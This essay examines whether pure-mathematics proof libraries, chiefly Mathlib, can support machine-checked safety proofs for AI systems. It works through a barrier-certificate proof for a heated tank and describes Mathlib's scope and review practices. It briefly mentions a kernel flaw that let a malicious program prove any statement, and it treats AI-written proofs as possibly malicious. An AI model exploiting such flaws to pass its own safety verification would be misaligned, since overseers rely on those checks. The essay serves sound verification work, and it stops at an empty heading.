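# Pure-mathematics libraries as a foundation for world-model safety proofs

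## Safety proofs about the physical world and the formal libraries behind them

Some researchers hope to use mathematical proof to make powerful AI systems safe. Before such a system took charge of anything dangerous, its developers would write a mathematical description of its surroundings, state how much risk of harm is acceptable, and prove that the system's actions keep the risk within that limit. A computer would then check every step of the proof.

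Safety proofs about the physical world rely on probability theory, the theory of systems that change over time, and control theory, which studies how to steer such systems. All of this mathematics has to be written in a form that a computer can check. The best-known library of mathematics in that form is Mathlib, which has several hundred contributors, most of whom wrote it with research mathematics in mind. People who want safety proofs disagree about whether Mathlib will ever contain what they need, and about what to build if it doesn't.

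### Proof assistants and kernels

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Formalization means writing a definition, theorem or proof in the language of such a program. Mathlib is a library for the proof assistant Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference*. The Lean FRO (Focused Research Organization), a non-profit, has developed Lean since 2023. Isabelle/HOL, Rocq and Mizar are also proof assistants, but mathematicians have not adopted any of them as widely as Lean, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

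*Introduction to Mathlib* (2026), a talk by Michael Rothgang of the formalization group at Bonn, describes how to prove a theorem using a formal library. The user imports the definitions and theorems she needs, writes the statement she wants to prove, and builds the proof with the help of tactics, which are programs that write parts of it. A tactic might do routine algebra or search for a known theorem that proves a missing step.

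Tactics are complicated and have bugs, so Lean does not rely on them to be correct. It converts what the user and the tactics produce into a proof term, a single expression in a very small language, and the kernel checks that term. The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that does the checking and that users have to trust. If a faulty tactic produces an invalid proof term, the kernel rejects it, so users don't need to trust the tactic. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to this part of Lean, gives this as the reason for keeping the kernel small and separate. A small kernel is also easier for outsiders to reimplement as a second check on proofs, which is useful because kernels can have bugs too. Lean FRO's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) report a fix for a flaw that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. In its roadmap (2026), Lean FRO aims to make rechecking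 with several independent kernels routine.

When the kernel accepts a theorem, the theorem follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems in its file and in everything the file imports. Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates this from the question of what the theorem means. A person still has to read the statement and the definitions inside it, and decide whether they capture what the author intended.

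Formal proofs are attractive for AI safety because whoever writes the proof need not be trustworthy. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that a proof can be extremely hard to find and still trivial to check; a checker for the proof assistant Metamath takes 300 lines of Python. An AI system whose workings nobody understands could therefore supply the proof that its own plan is safe. In their guide, Lean's developers class unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. For high-risk uses, they recommend that someone write the statement in a trusted file and run a tool called comparator, which builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment and then rechecks it against that statement.

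### What a library is for

A kernel contains little beyond the rules of logic. Proving that a voltage varies continuously requires a definition of continuity, which needs a definition of distance, which needs the real numbers, which somebody has to construct from simpler objects. Each definition also needs dozens of small theorems about it before it is useful. A formal library is a collection of such definitions and theorems that later work can import. Lean FRO compares it to the standard libraries that save programmers from rewriting basic data structures for every application, and considers building proofs from scratch impractical.

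*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) counts 308,129 declarations, such as definitions and theorems, and 8.4 million links in which one declaration uses another, or about 27 links per declaration. A deep result depends on many others. In September 2026 AI agents at Anthropic wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

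Libraries help the reader of a theorem as well as its author. Rothgang advises reviewers of a stranger's formalization to check its definitions with particular care, and advises authors to use Mathlib's definitions where possible. A mistake in a definition of probability is more likely to have been found if thousands of theorems already rest on it than if a safety engineer wrote it last week.

Mathlib dates from 2017. Its users run it as an open-source project in which every addition must pass review. By Rothgang's count in August 2026, it held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, including many entries that Lean generates automatically. It had 770 contributors and 60 reviewers, 28 of whom were maintainers who could accept new material. Rothgang's autumn 2025 talk *Growing mathlib* gave a figure of 230,000 theorems, so the number of theorems grew by about a quarter in under a year. The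 mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), put the library's length at 2.3 million lines of code.

Some formal libraries are longer than Mathlib. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.7 million lines for Mizar's library and 4.8 million for Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, though about half the articles in the latter verify particular algorithms. Mathlib's contributors have deliberately kept it a single library whose parts are all compatible, because they think any area of mathematics may prove useful in combination with any other.

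Much formal work sits outside Mathlib in downstream libraries, which import it and need updating when it changes. Baanen and colleagues describe generalizations, reorganizations and syntax changes as exceedingly common, and any of these can stop older code from compiling. When a contributor renames a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months with a warning, which takes care of the simplest cases. Baanen and colleagues warn that if keeping up becomes too onerous, downstream developers may find it impossible to contribute their results back to Mathlib. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert, a library that depends on Mathlib, to verify algorithms for releasing statistics without exposing the individuals behind them. A formal library for power systems or robot control would probably start out downstream too.

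### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, presents safety by proof in its most general form. The paper argues that testing can uncover failures but cannot quantify the ones it misses. ChatGPT, it notes, was evaluated for months before its release, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. The paper proposes equipping an AI system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which together yield a quantitative guarantee.

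Power grids, one of the applications they name, are a convenient example. Suppose an AI controller must balance supply and demand on a national grid. If demand exceeds generation, the frequency of the current drops, and if it drops too far, generators disconnect themselves and the power goes out. The controller reads meters every few minutes and can raise or lower generation, charge or discharge batteries, or cut off some customers.

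The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. Dalrymple and colleagues write it as a function

m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)),

where S is the set of states the world can be in, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Δ stands for probability distributions over whatever follows it, and 𝒫 for sets of them. So for each state of the grid and each action, the model gives a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next meter readings. A single distribution is enough where the modeller can put honest probabilities on things, as with errors in a wind forecast. A set is better where she cannot, as with what a human operator will do in an emergency. The guarantee then has to hold for every distribution in the set. The model need not cover the whole world, only whatever bears on the specification.

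The safety specification is a precise statement of which outcomes in the world model are acceptable. Formally, it is a function ψ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (the controller's rule for choosing actions based on past observations and actions) and a world model m. For the grid, ψ(π, m) might be the highest probability the model allows that the frequency leaves the band from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz at any point in the next 24 hours. In this example, we assume the limit on that probability is one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's own criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

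The verifier is a procedure that computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in the permissible range, which for the grid is zero to one in a million. The paper's scale for verifiers runs from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. According to the paper, strong guarantees need level 8 or above. A sound upper bound on the probability of failure and an ordinary formal proof are both at level 9.

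At that level a proof assistant can do the verifier's work. Somebody, or some AI system, supplies a certificate, meaning a mathematical object that is easy to check and whose existence implies that the specification holds, together with a proof of that implication, and the kernel checks it. The resulting theorem, for a controller π and a model m, is roughly

Pr(frequency outside 49.5–50.5 Hz at some time within 24 hours) ≤ 10⁻⁶

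for every random process that π and m allow. Nobody needs to look inside the controller, which may be a neural network that no one can interpret, provided the theorem covers what it actually does.

### How such a theorem differs from one about prime numbers

A kernel can check the theorem about the grid just as it can check the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, since both concern mathematical objects. But the grid theorem is about trajectories, the paths that a system's state can follow through time, which have little in common with prime numbers. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, each dependent on what happened before, while weather and customers change the state between decisions. There are infinitely many possible paths. To state the theorem, a library needs definitions of a random process and a system under feedback control, and often of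 a differential equation with random disturbances. To prove it, the library also needs theorems that bound the chance of ever entering a bad region, which is harder than bounding the chance of being in one at a given moment.

The theorem about primes is about the primes themselves, whereas engineers care about actual blackouts, and the grid theorem applies to those only through the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a policy provably meets its specification in the model over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over the 288 steps of a day, an ε of one in a million gives about 0.9997, and an ε of one in a thousand gives about 0.75. The probability of a model error can easily be much larger than the one-in-a-million figure in the proof, which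 is why some critics doubt the world models more than the proofs.

A theorem about primes needs proving only once, but a safety proof about a power grid must be redone whenever the model changes to reflect power stations being added or retired. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or falls back to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They expect verification to take less work with repetition, once good specifications and methods exist. Much of that saving would have to come from libraries, since a second proof about a grid is easier only if it can import most of the first.

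### Three positions on where the foundations will come from

One position is that Mathlib will not supply the applied theory that safety proofs use. Its contributors and reviewers are mostly research mathematicians, and its culture and incentives favor general results that interest them.

Others think safety proofs should be built on purpose-built languages and domain libraries, which are formal libraries for one applied field such as physics or computer science. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is backing a version of this approach through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme that includes a language for world models, specifications and certificates.

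A view contrary to both is that general libraries will grow to cover the need, as they have grown to cover much else. The Lean FRO tells readers interested in AI safety verification that Mathlib probably has the foundations they want, "already formalized and ready to use".

A person can be both pessimistic about Mathlib and enthusiastic about purpose-built languages, but neither view implies the other. For example, an engineer might want a dedicated language for describing power grids even if Mathlib's reviewers welcomed control theory.

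## A worked example: one small safety proof and the mathematics it uses

A heated tank is much simpler than a power grid, but a safety proof for either has the same parts: a random process, an upper bound on the chance of ever entering a bad region, and a certificate.

Let X(t) be the tank's deviation from its target temperature after t minutes, in degrees. Each minute the controller removes a tenth of the deviation, and draughts and incoming liquid add a random disturbance W(t):

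X(t+1) = 0.9 X(t) + W(t).

The disturbances are independent of each other, with mean 0 and variance 0.01, so a typical one is about a tenth of a degree. The tank starts 1 degree too warm, and a deviation of 5 degrees or more in either direction is unsafe. The claim is that the probability of the tank reaching an unsafe temperature in the first 100 minutes is at most 0.08.

### The proof

The proof uses the function B(x) = x²/25, which control theorists call a barrier certificate. B is never negative, equals 0.04 at the start, and reaches 1 exactly when the deviation reaches 5 degrees. The proof shows that B is unlikely to rise from 0.04 to 1.

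Take X(t) as given, with W(t) still to come. The average of B(X(t+1)) over the possible disturbances is a conditional expectation, and its symbol is E[B(X(t+1)) | X(t)]. To compute it, square the equation for the tank:

(0.9 X(t) + W(t))² = 0.81 X(t)² + 1.8 X(t) W(t) + W(t)².

The middle term averages to zero, because W(t) has mean 0 whatever X(t) happens to be. The last term averages to 0.01. Dividing by 25 gives

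E[B(X(t+1)) | X(t)] = 0.81 B(X(t)) + 0.0004 ≤ B(X(t)) + 0.0004.

So B rises by at most 0.0004 a minute on average. A process with this property is a c-martingale, here with c = 0.0004. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. B narrowly fails to be one, but adding an allowance for the rises still to come fixes this:

S(t) = B(X(t)) + 0.0004 × (100 − t).

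Each minute B gains at most 0.0004 on average and the allowance shrinks by exactly 0.0004, so S is a supermartingale. It starts at 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 and stays non-negative through minute 100. If the tank becomes unsafe during that time, S is at least 1.

The last step uses a maximal inequality called Ville's inequality. If a non-negative supermartingale starts at s, the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most s/λ. To see why, think of S as the wealth in pounds of a gambler whose game never favours her. She starts with 8 pence and goes home as soon as she has a pound or when 100 minutes are up. No rule for when to stop can make such a game profitable, so she goes home with 8 pence or less on average. Since she can't go into debt, her average would exceed 8 pence if she reached a pound more than 8% of the time. So S reaches 1 with probability at most 0.08, and the tank becomes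 unsafe with at most the same probability.

Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018) prove the general version in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. Suppose a non-negative function B is at most γ on the starting states, at least 1 on the unsafe states, and a c-martingale. Then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most γ + cT. For the tank, this bound is 0.04 + 0.0004 × 100 = 0.08. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* emphasizes that this method avoids computing which states the system can reach, which is often the hardest part for complicated systems.

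The time limit matters because the bound grows every minute, and after 2,400 minutes (40 hours) it reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. A guarantee for all time would need B to be a supermartingale, and Jagtap and colleagues note that this requires the noise to vanish at the system's resting point. The tank's noise never does. If its disturbances follow a normal distribution, there is a tiny chance each minute of a 10-degree jump, and over unlimited time one is certain to happen.

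### One certificate for a class of tanks

The same proof works for any coefficient a between −1 and 1, not only 0.9. The one-step calculation then gives a² B(X(t)) + 0.0004, which is at most B(X(t)) + 0.0004, so B certifies the same 0.08. The coefficient can also change from minute to minute within this range, in response to what has happened so far, because the calculation deals with one step at a time. At 1.01 the inequality fails, because deviations then tend to grow.

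The disturbances can also follow any distribution, and a different one each minute, as long as each has mean 0 and variance at most 0.01 given the past, because the proof uses only those two properties. Dalrymple and colleagues' world models need guarantees of this kind, and here one line of algebra covers infinitely many distributions. The proof also still applies if an engineer replaces the heater and the coefficient moves from 0.9 to 0.95.

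### Why the bound is loose

The real risk is usually far smaller than 0.08. Once the tank has settled, the variance v of X(t) satisfies v = 0.81v + 0.01, so v is about 0.053 and the standard deviation is about 0.23 degrees. The 5-degree limit is nearly 22 standard deviations away. If the noise is normally distributed, the probability of reaching the limit within 100 minutes is less than one in 10⁹⁰.

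De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, show where the slack in Ville's inequality comes from. They split a supermartingale's starting value exactly into four parts: the level times the probability of reaching it, the average overshoot when the process crosses the level, the average amount by which the process was expected to fall before crossing, and the average value left on paths that never cross. For a tank with normal noise, the expected fall takes up about 0.078 of the starting 0.08 and the leftover value about 0.002, which leaves almost nothing for actual failures.

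The expected fall is large because the proof replaced 0.81 B with B, which ignores the controller's pull toward the target. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound that keeps the 0.81, but for the tank it gives 1 − 0.96 × 0.9996¹⁰⁰, or about 0.078, which is only slightly better.

The reason is that some kinds of noise are that dangerous. Suppose the disturbance is zero except with probability 0.0004, in which case it is +5 or −5 degrees with equal chance. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 25 × 0.0004 = 0.01, as required. A tank that starts on target stays there until the first jump, which takes it straight to an unsafe temperature. The probability of a jump within 100 minutes is 1 − 0.9996¹⁰⁰, or about 0.039. The formula of Cosner and colleagues gives exactly the same number for this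 tank, so no argument from the mean and variance alone can improve on the formula in this case.

A tighter bound requires more assumptions about the noise. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) replaces Ville's inequality with Freedman's inequality, which uses caps on both the variance and the size of any single jump, and gives a range of parameters for which the resulting guarantee is stronger. One can also keep Ville's inequality and choose a function that grows faster than x², which works if large disturbances are rare enough. The table shows the bounds that several assumptions give for the tank over 100 minutes. In every row the noise has mean 0 and variance 0.01.

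| Coefficient | Further assumption about the noise | Argument | Bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | none | Ville's inequality with x²/25 | 0.08 |
| exactly 1 | no disturbance above 0.5 degrees | Freedman's inequality | 0.0056 |
| −1 to 1 | normal distribution | Ville's inequality with cosh(4x)/cosh(20) | 0.00034 |
| −0.9 to 0.9 | normal distribution | Ville's inequality with exp(9.5(x² − 25)) | below 10⁻⁹⁴ |
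| −0.9 to 0.9 | no disturbance above 0.5 degrees | 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5 | 0 |

In the bottom row, a tank inside the limits can't leave them in one step, so it never leaves. The proof needs no probability theory.

A safety specification might require a bound of one in a million, as in the grid example, and only the last two rows meet it. Both need a controller that reliably shrinks deviations and a strong assumption about extreme disturbances. The 10⁻⁹⁴ figure comes from the extreme tails of the normal distribution, where nobody could ever collect data from a tank.

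### Three layers of mathematics

The ingredients of the proof come from three layers, which differ in who else would use them.

The general theory used in the proof consists of conditional expectation, independence, supermartingales and the maximal inequality, none of which concerns tanks or control. De la Peña and colleagues study Ville's inequality for statistical tests that let an experimenter look at the data as they arrive, and mathematicians working on finance use much of the same theory.

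Theory of the system type covers controlled random processes in general. It includes definitions of a system with a state, a controller and a disturbance, and of the probability of reaching an unsafe set within T steps. It also includes the theorem that a barrier certificate bounds that probability by γ + cT. The tank example needs little from this layer, since Jagtap and colleagues prove their theorem in a few lines once they have the maximal inequality. But any engineer working with a discrete-time random system could use the layer.

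The domain facts are the coefficient 0.9, the variance 0.01, the starting point, the 5-degree limit and the 100 minutes. The proof does not show that 0.9 describes any real tank. The function x²/25 and the algebra that checks it also belong in this layer, since someone has to choose the function for this tank. The layer fits in a paragraph here, but for a national grid it would include every power station and line, and would probably be by far the largest of the three.

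The layers matter because different people would build them. Research mathematicians have their own reasons to formalize general theory, while only the people running a tank have reason to formalize the facts about it. The theory of the system type has no obvious builder, because it is too specialized to interest most mathematicians and too general for any one company to see it as its job.

Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, are building part of it in a library outside Mathlib. They pair each kind of certificate with a theorem that states exactly when it implies the property an engineer wants. Their main example is the Lyapunov function, a close relative of B for systems without noise. If this function never increases as the system evolves, and meets a few other conditions, a system that starts near its resting point stays near it. *Comparative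 Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) traces barrier certificates back to this idea. The results Doll and Shames list cover stability and the behaviour of connected systems, but not barrier certificates for random systems.

### What Mathlib already has for the tank

Mathlib covers nearly all of the general theory. Its *Conditional expectation* constructs the average used in the one-step calculation, for much more general quantities than temperatures. *Probabilistic properties of the conditional expectation* proves that conditioning a quantity on something independent of it doesn't change its average, which is why W(t)² averages to 0.01 whatever X(t) is. *Martingales* defines supermartingales.

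A proof about X(0), X(1), X(2) and so on assumes that a random process obeying the tank's equation exists, so the process must also be constructed. Mathlib's building block is the Markov kernel, a rule that assigns to each state a probability distribution over what comes next. This is the same kind of object as Dalrymple and colleagues' world model with a single distribution for each state and action. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) cites a Mathlib formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which joins a sequence of such kernels into one random process.

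The maximal inequality needs some extra work. As of December 2025, the documentation for Mathlib's *Optional stopping theorem (fair game theorem)* includes Doob's maximal inequality for non-negative submartingales, which are processes whose expected next value is never below the present one. If the tank's coefficient were 1, X(t)² would be a submartingale with an average of 2 at minute 100, and Doob's inequality would directly give a bound of 2/25 = 0.08. With a coefficient of 0.9, X(t)² is neither a submartingale nor a supermartingale, because on average it rises when the deviation is below 0.23 degrees and falls when it is above.

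The optional stopping theorem in the same file fills this gap. It states that, for two bounded stopping times, one never later than the other, a submartingale's average at the later time is at least as large as its average at the earlier one. The negative of S is a submartingale, so the theorem applies to it with minute 0 as the earlier time and the gambler's stopping time as the later one. This shows that the average of S when she stops is at most 0.08. The argument about pounds and pence then completes the proof. Formalizing this would be quick for an experienced Lean user.

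The Lean proof also needs steps that a textbook would skip. It must first show that X(t)² has a finite average for every t, which follows by induction because each minute's average is 0.81 times the previous one plus 0.01. It must also show that X(t) depends only on the starting temperature and earlier disturbances, which makes W(t) independent of X(t).

For a discrete-time system like the tank, the general theory is nearly complete and mainly lacks the short theorem about barrier certificates, but few real systems are this simple.

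### What harder systems add

Real temperatures change continuously. In continuous time the recursion becomes a stochastic differential equation,

dX = −0.105 X dt + 0.105 dβ,

which has the same behaviour as the original from one minute to the next. Here β is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent and normal. The path is too jagged for ordinary calculus, so the chain rule needs an extra term, which Itô's formula supplies:

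d(X²) = (−0.211 X² + 0.0111) dt + 0.211 X dβ.

The term 0.0111 replaces the variance 0.01. The same certificate now gives a bound of about 0.084, which also covers the moments between the minutes. The algebra is hardly longer, but it relies on the theory of Brownian motion and of integrals along it, which Mathlib covers less fully. According to *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026), Mathlib defines pre-Brownian motion, while the finance library has its own proof of Itô's formula.

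The theory of the system type also grows. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) starts from a partial differential equation whose solution is the exact probability of staying safe, then relaxes it into inequalities that a certificate can satisfy. Under conditions on the noise and on the edge of the safe region, it proves that a polynomial certificate exists if the system is safe with some margin. This result is useful to anyone searching for a certificate, but formalizing it would also require the theory of the equation.

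Many controllers switch between modes. Suppose the heater sticks on and adds half a degree each minute. The deviation then drifts toward 0.5/0.1 = 5 degrees, which is the unsafe limit, so the tank's safety depends on how long the fault lasts. A proof needs a certificate for each mode and conditions on what happens at each switch. The standard framework is the hybrid system, which combines continuous change with sudden jumps. *Repeated Binary Direct Collinear Impacts Under Incremental Contact Laws With Residual Indentation* (2026), a study of colliding bodies, includes a general Lean library for hybrid systems. One of its results assumes that a differential equation has solutions over short times, because Mathlib lacked Peano's existence theorem, which guarantees them. Peano proved the theorem in the nineteenth century, and most textbooks on differential equations include it.

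Heat also flows through space, so a large tank is warmer near the heater and one number no longer describes its state. The state is now a temperature profile, a function that assigns a temperature to every point in the tank, and it changes according to a partial differential equation. Before addressing safety, a proof must establish that the equation has solutions and how smooth they are. *Formalization of De Giorgi--Nash--Moser Theory in Lean* (2026) formalizes a classic theory of smoothness that applies even when a material conducts heat unevenly. The formalization required building much of the underlying analysis first, with extensive help from language models.

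If a neural-network controller applies a correction N(x) when the deviation is x, then X(t+1) = 0.9 X(t) + N(X(t)) + W(t). The probability theory stays the same, but the proof now needs an inequality about the network. If (0.9x + N(x))² ≤ x² + 0.01 for every x, then B rises by at most 0.0008 a minute on average, and the bound is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. The inequality only has to hold between −5 and 5 degrees, since a tank beyond those limits has already failed. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) shows that the usual conditions can be needlessly strict about unsafe states, and proposes less conservative ones.

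The difficulty is checking the inequality at all of the infinitely many points in the range. Many networks are piecewise linear, so for a network with one input, a program can find the pieces and check each one. With hundreds of inputs, there can be far too many pieces to list, and the program has to bound the network's output over whole regions instead. ARIA sees no problem in principle with neural networks, because mathematically they are continuous functions, and its practical concern is their size. A safety proof for a network controlling the tank would therefore need very little new probability theory from Mathlib, but it would need fast, formally verified programs for bounding large networks and a proof that the network's rounded computer arithmetic stays close enough to the exact function N.

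## The case that Mathlib's culture and incentives keep applied mathematics out

Nobody seems to have argued this position in full. It has to be pieced together from the rules that Mathlib's maintainers publish, their debates on Zulip (the chat site where Lean users plan their work), and the accounts of people whose contributions they steered elsewhere. Many of the maintainers whose remarks support the argument would reject its conclusion. The argument is that Mathlib's practices keep applied mathematics out even if nobody dislikes it. Volunteers, mostly research mathematicians, write whatever interests them. The roughly 30 maintainers must approve every change and then keep it working indefinitely, so they are wary of fields they don't know. They also ask for very general definitions, which engineers find hard to read, and engineers who meet these demands still get little professional credit.

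### Contributors choose their own topics

In *How do you decide what to add to mathlib?*, a newcomer, Mushtak (2024), asked whether the community's list of missing undergraduate topics was its first priority. Buzzard replied that it was not, and that many of those results were missing because "we don't particularly need them". Yury Kudryashov explained that nobody decides what to formalize, and that people generally choose a big goal and formalize whatever it requires.

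Many of the goals that shaped the early library came from number theory and geometry. Computer scientists did most of the formalizing before 2017, as Buzzard (2022) recalls in *What is the point of computers?*, and no proof assistant then had a definition of schemes, a basic object in algebraic geometry. He and two colleagues went on to spend eight months and about 16,000 lines defining perfectoid spaces, the invention for which Peter Scholze won a Fields Medal. Buzzard admits that this was partly a publicity stunt to make mathematicians notice proof assistants. Most of the results in a classic treatise on general topology entered Mathlib as a by-product. He gave a blog post of February 2020 the title *Where is the fashionable mathematics?*

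Buzzard also warns mathematicians not to expect computer scientists to formalize a subject like Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory, because most of them know nothing about it. "It has to be us," he writes. By the same reasoning, number theorists will not formalize control theory.

In March 2023 Schäg, in *Control theory for LTI systems*, listed the contents of a standard control theory course, including Laplace transforms, feedback loops, stability criteria and Nyquist diagrams, and asked how much work it would be to formalize them. Buzzard guessed several person-years at least, and several more if Schäg wanted to run the functions to get numbers. Eric Wieser pointed out that Mathlib already had the matrix exponential, which solves linear differential equations. He was interested in the project but doubted that he would have time before finishing his PhD. Buzzard also said that contour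 integration was unfinished and that someone had to find the right person for the job. Schäg wrote that this dampened his ambition.

Nobody in that exchange called control theory unsuitable, so the exchange is evidence of a labour shortage, not gatekeeping. It also suggests a reply to the whole argument, which is that control theorists could do what the number theorists did. By Buzzard's account, a handful of enthusiasts started Mathlib, and in four years it went from almost nothing to master's-level number theory and commutative algebra. But those enthusiasts were formalizing their own subject for their own colleagues, and control theory has not yet had a comparable group inside Mathlib. Doll and Shames are building their control library outside it.

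### What counts as in scope

The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* says that small additions to existing theories are almost always welcome. For a completely new theory, it asks contributors to consider whether mathematics departments typically teach or study the material, and whether it falls within the maintainers' mathematical interests. It cautions against thinking of Mathlib's remit as "all of mathematics and related areas", and suggests considering a separate repository that imports Mathlib for topics far from the maintainers' expertise.

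Mathlib's maintainers disagree about how much mathematics it should include. In *scope of mathlib*, a discussion that Paulino (2022) opened, Johan Commelin thought that 99% of academic mathematics should be in scope in theory, while Buzzard described the focus as whatever mathematics departments were doing in 2022. Three years later, in Mushtak's thread, Buzzard's personal test was "things discussed in lectures or seminars in the top maths departments in the world". Patrick Massot, who joined the project very early, called its broad scope "kind of a historical accident" and expected it to narrow as more people used Lean. Kim Morrison strongly encouraged a separate repository for anything that people in other fields would not use. Joseph Myers, who calls himself a maximalist, would accept anything likely to be reused, eventually in several repositories that the community keeps compatible every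 day. Morrison liked the idea of linked repositories and estimated that it would need at least one full-time technical employee.

In *Is there a plan to offload Mathlib.Computability to Cslib?*, Chou (2025) asked for a clear policy. Buzzard answered that every attempt to write one had failed because it is hard to get 30 people to agree. So a control engineer can't know in advance whether a year's work will be welcome, and the safe choice is to build outside Mathlib.

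In June 2025, Montesi offered Mathlib a theory of labelled transition systems (*Labelled Transition Systems (LTS)*, 2025). Such a system consists of a set of states, a set of labels, and a rule for which states can follow which under each label. If one reads the labels as actions, this is Dalrymple and colleagues' world model without the probabilities and observations. Computer scientists use these systems to prove that compilers are correct and that concurrent programs behave as intended. Massot asked whether Montesi had mathematical applications in mind. Montesi replied that the results were general and heavily reused, and that the automata already in Mathlib were special cases. Massot doubted that any maintainer was competent to review the work, and predicted that contributions in this area would stall and frustrate everybody. He suggested a separate computer science library, which Montesi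 had started by early July (*cslib*, 2025).

Pure mathematics can fail the same test. In *Sequencelib*, Walter Moreira and Joe Stubbs (2026) describe formalizing some results about Sylvester's sequence (2, 3, 7, 43, 1807, ...), in which each number is one more than the product of all the numbers before it. The results came from an exercise in a well-known textbook, and the two hoped to contribute them to Mathlib. After a discussion with some of the main maintainers, the results went to a separate library for integer sequences instead.

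That library, Sequencelib, accepts theorems that are not in their most general form, and it favours definitions that Lean can run. It defines the powers of primes twice, once using Mathlib in a form Lean can't run and once in a form it can. Moreira and Stubbs have since used an automated pipeline to add more than 25,000 sequences and 1.6 million theorems, each giving the value of one term. Reviewers could never have read that many theorems, and few Mathlib users would want them, so the separate library probably served everyone better.

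Sylvester's sequence is pure mathematics, so the case is weak evidence of prejudice against applications and better evidence that maintainers turn away specialized material, which would include most theory written for a particular kind of controller. Advice to people with applied topics has sometimes been more encouraging. When Zheng (2025) asked in *Place for numeric methods* where to put methods for solving linear equations, one person replied that theoretical results could definitely go into Mathlib. In the thread that Chou started, Mario Carneiro opposed moving the theory of computation out of Mathlib and denied that "being more CS than math" was a sufficient reason.

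Defenders of the policy can also say that a separate library loses little, since it can import everything in Mathlib. The main loss is that Mathlib cannot import a library that depends on it. If Montesi's library imports Mathlib, nobody working inside Mathlib can build on his definitions, a problem he raised himself. This matters less for safety proofs, because they would come at the end of the import chain and could import both libraries.

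### Review and upkeep

Anyone who wants to change Mathlib submits a pull request, a proposed set of edits. Automated programs check that the whole library still compiles and that the new code follows the style rules. Anyone may comment. If an official reviewer thinks the request is ready, they notify the maintainers, one of whom gives final approval. In the year before Baanen and colleagues wrote, a reviewer had approved about a third of the accepted requests before a maintainer did.

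Lean checks the proofs, so reviewers spend their effort on what it can't check: whether a definition means what its author intended, whether the theorems assume too much, and whether other people will be able to use them. The Lean community's *Mathlib's values* gives one reason for the high standard. When maintainers accept code, they promise to update it for every later version of Lean and every change to the library. They can keep that promise only for mathematics that they or their colleagues understand.

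Mathlib's contributors already spend a good deal of their time maintaining existing work. From 2021 to 2023 they translated the library from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which is effectively a different language. To finish quickly, they left more than 5,000 notes marking awkward spots, and about 1,500 of these still needed attention in 2025. A new version of Lean also comes out every month, often with changes that break existing proofs.

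Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open pull requests in 2025, and by September of that year the Lean community put the figure at just under 2,000, or more than 60 per maintainer. Some of these are drafts or are waiting for their contributors to revise them, but the people closest to the process think review is the main constraint. In the thread that Chou started, Ruben Van de Velde said the practical limit on Mathlib's scope was whether maintainers were available to review new material. When Chou suggested recruiting reviewers from the new computer science library, Buzzard answered that nobody could make them appear out of nowhere. *MathlibPR*, a 2026 paper that tests whether language models could help, also identifies human review as the bottleneck. The blogger thequantummilkman writes in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* that AI tools are adding to the queue.

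A shortage of reviewers hurts some fields more than others. Several experts can review a new theorem in algebra, but there may be nobody suitable to review one in control theory. Tanner Duve told Chou that his basic results about Turing degrees, which measure how far a problem is beyond any computer's reach, took a while to get into Mathlib because the subject was outside the maintainers' interests. Dillies traced the imbalance to Mathlib's origins. Other proof assistants already supported computer science well, and Mathlib developed partly in reaction to that, so its reviewers know other subjects.

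A safety engineer should still want this kind of review, since a kernel can't detect a wrong definition of risk. Review also keeps definitions compatible. Montesi complained that programming-language researchers have written many Rocq formalizations that don't fit together. A dozen control groups that each wrote their own definition of a feedback system would have the same problem. But Mathlib's maintainers can supply strict review only for the subjects they know.

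### The derivative as an example

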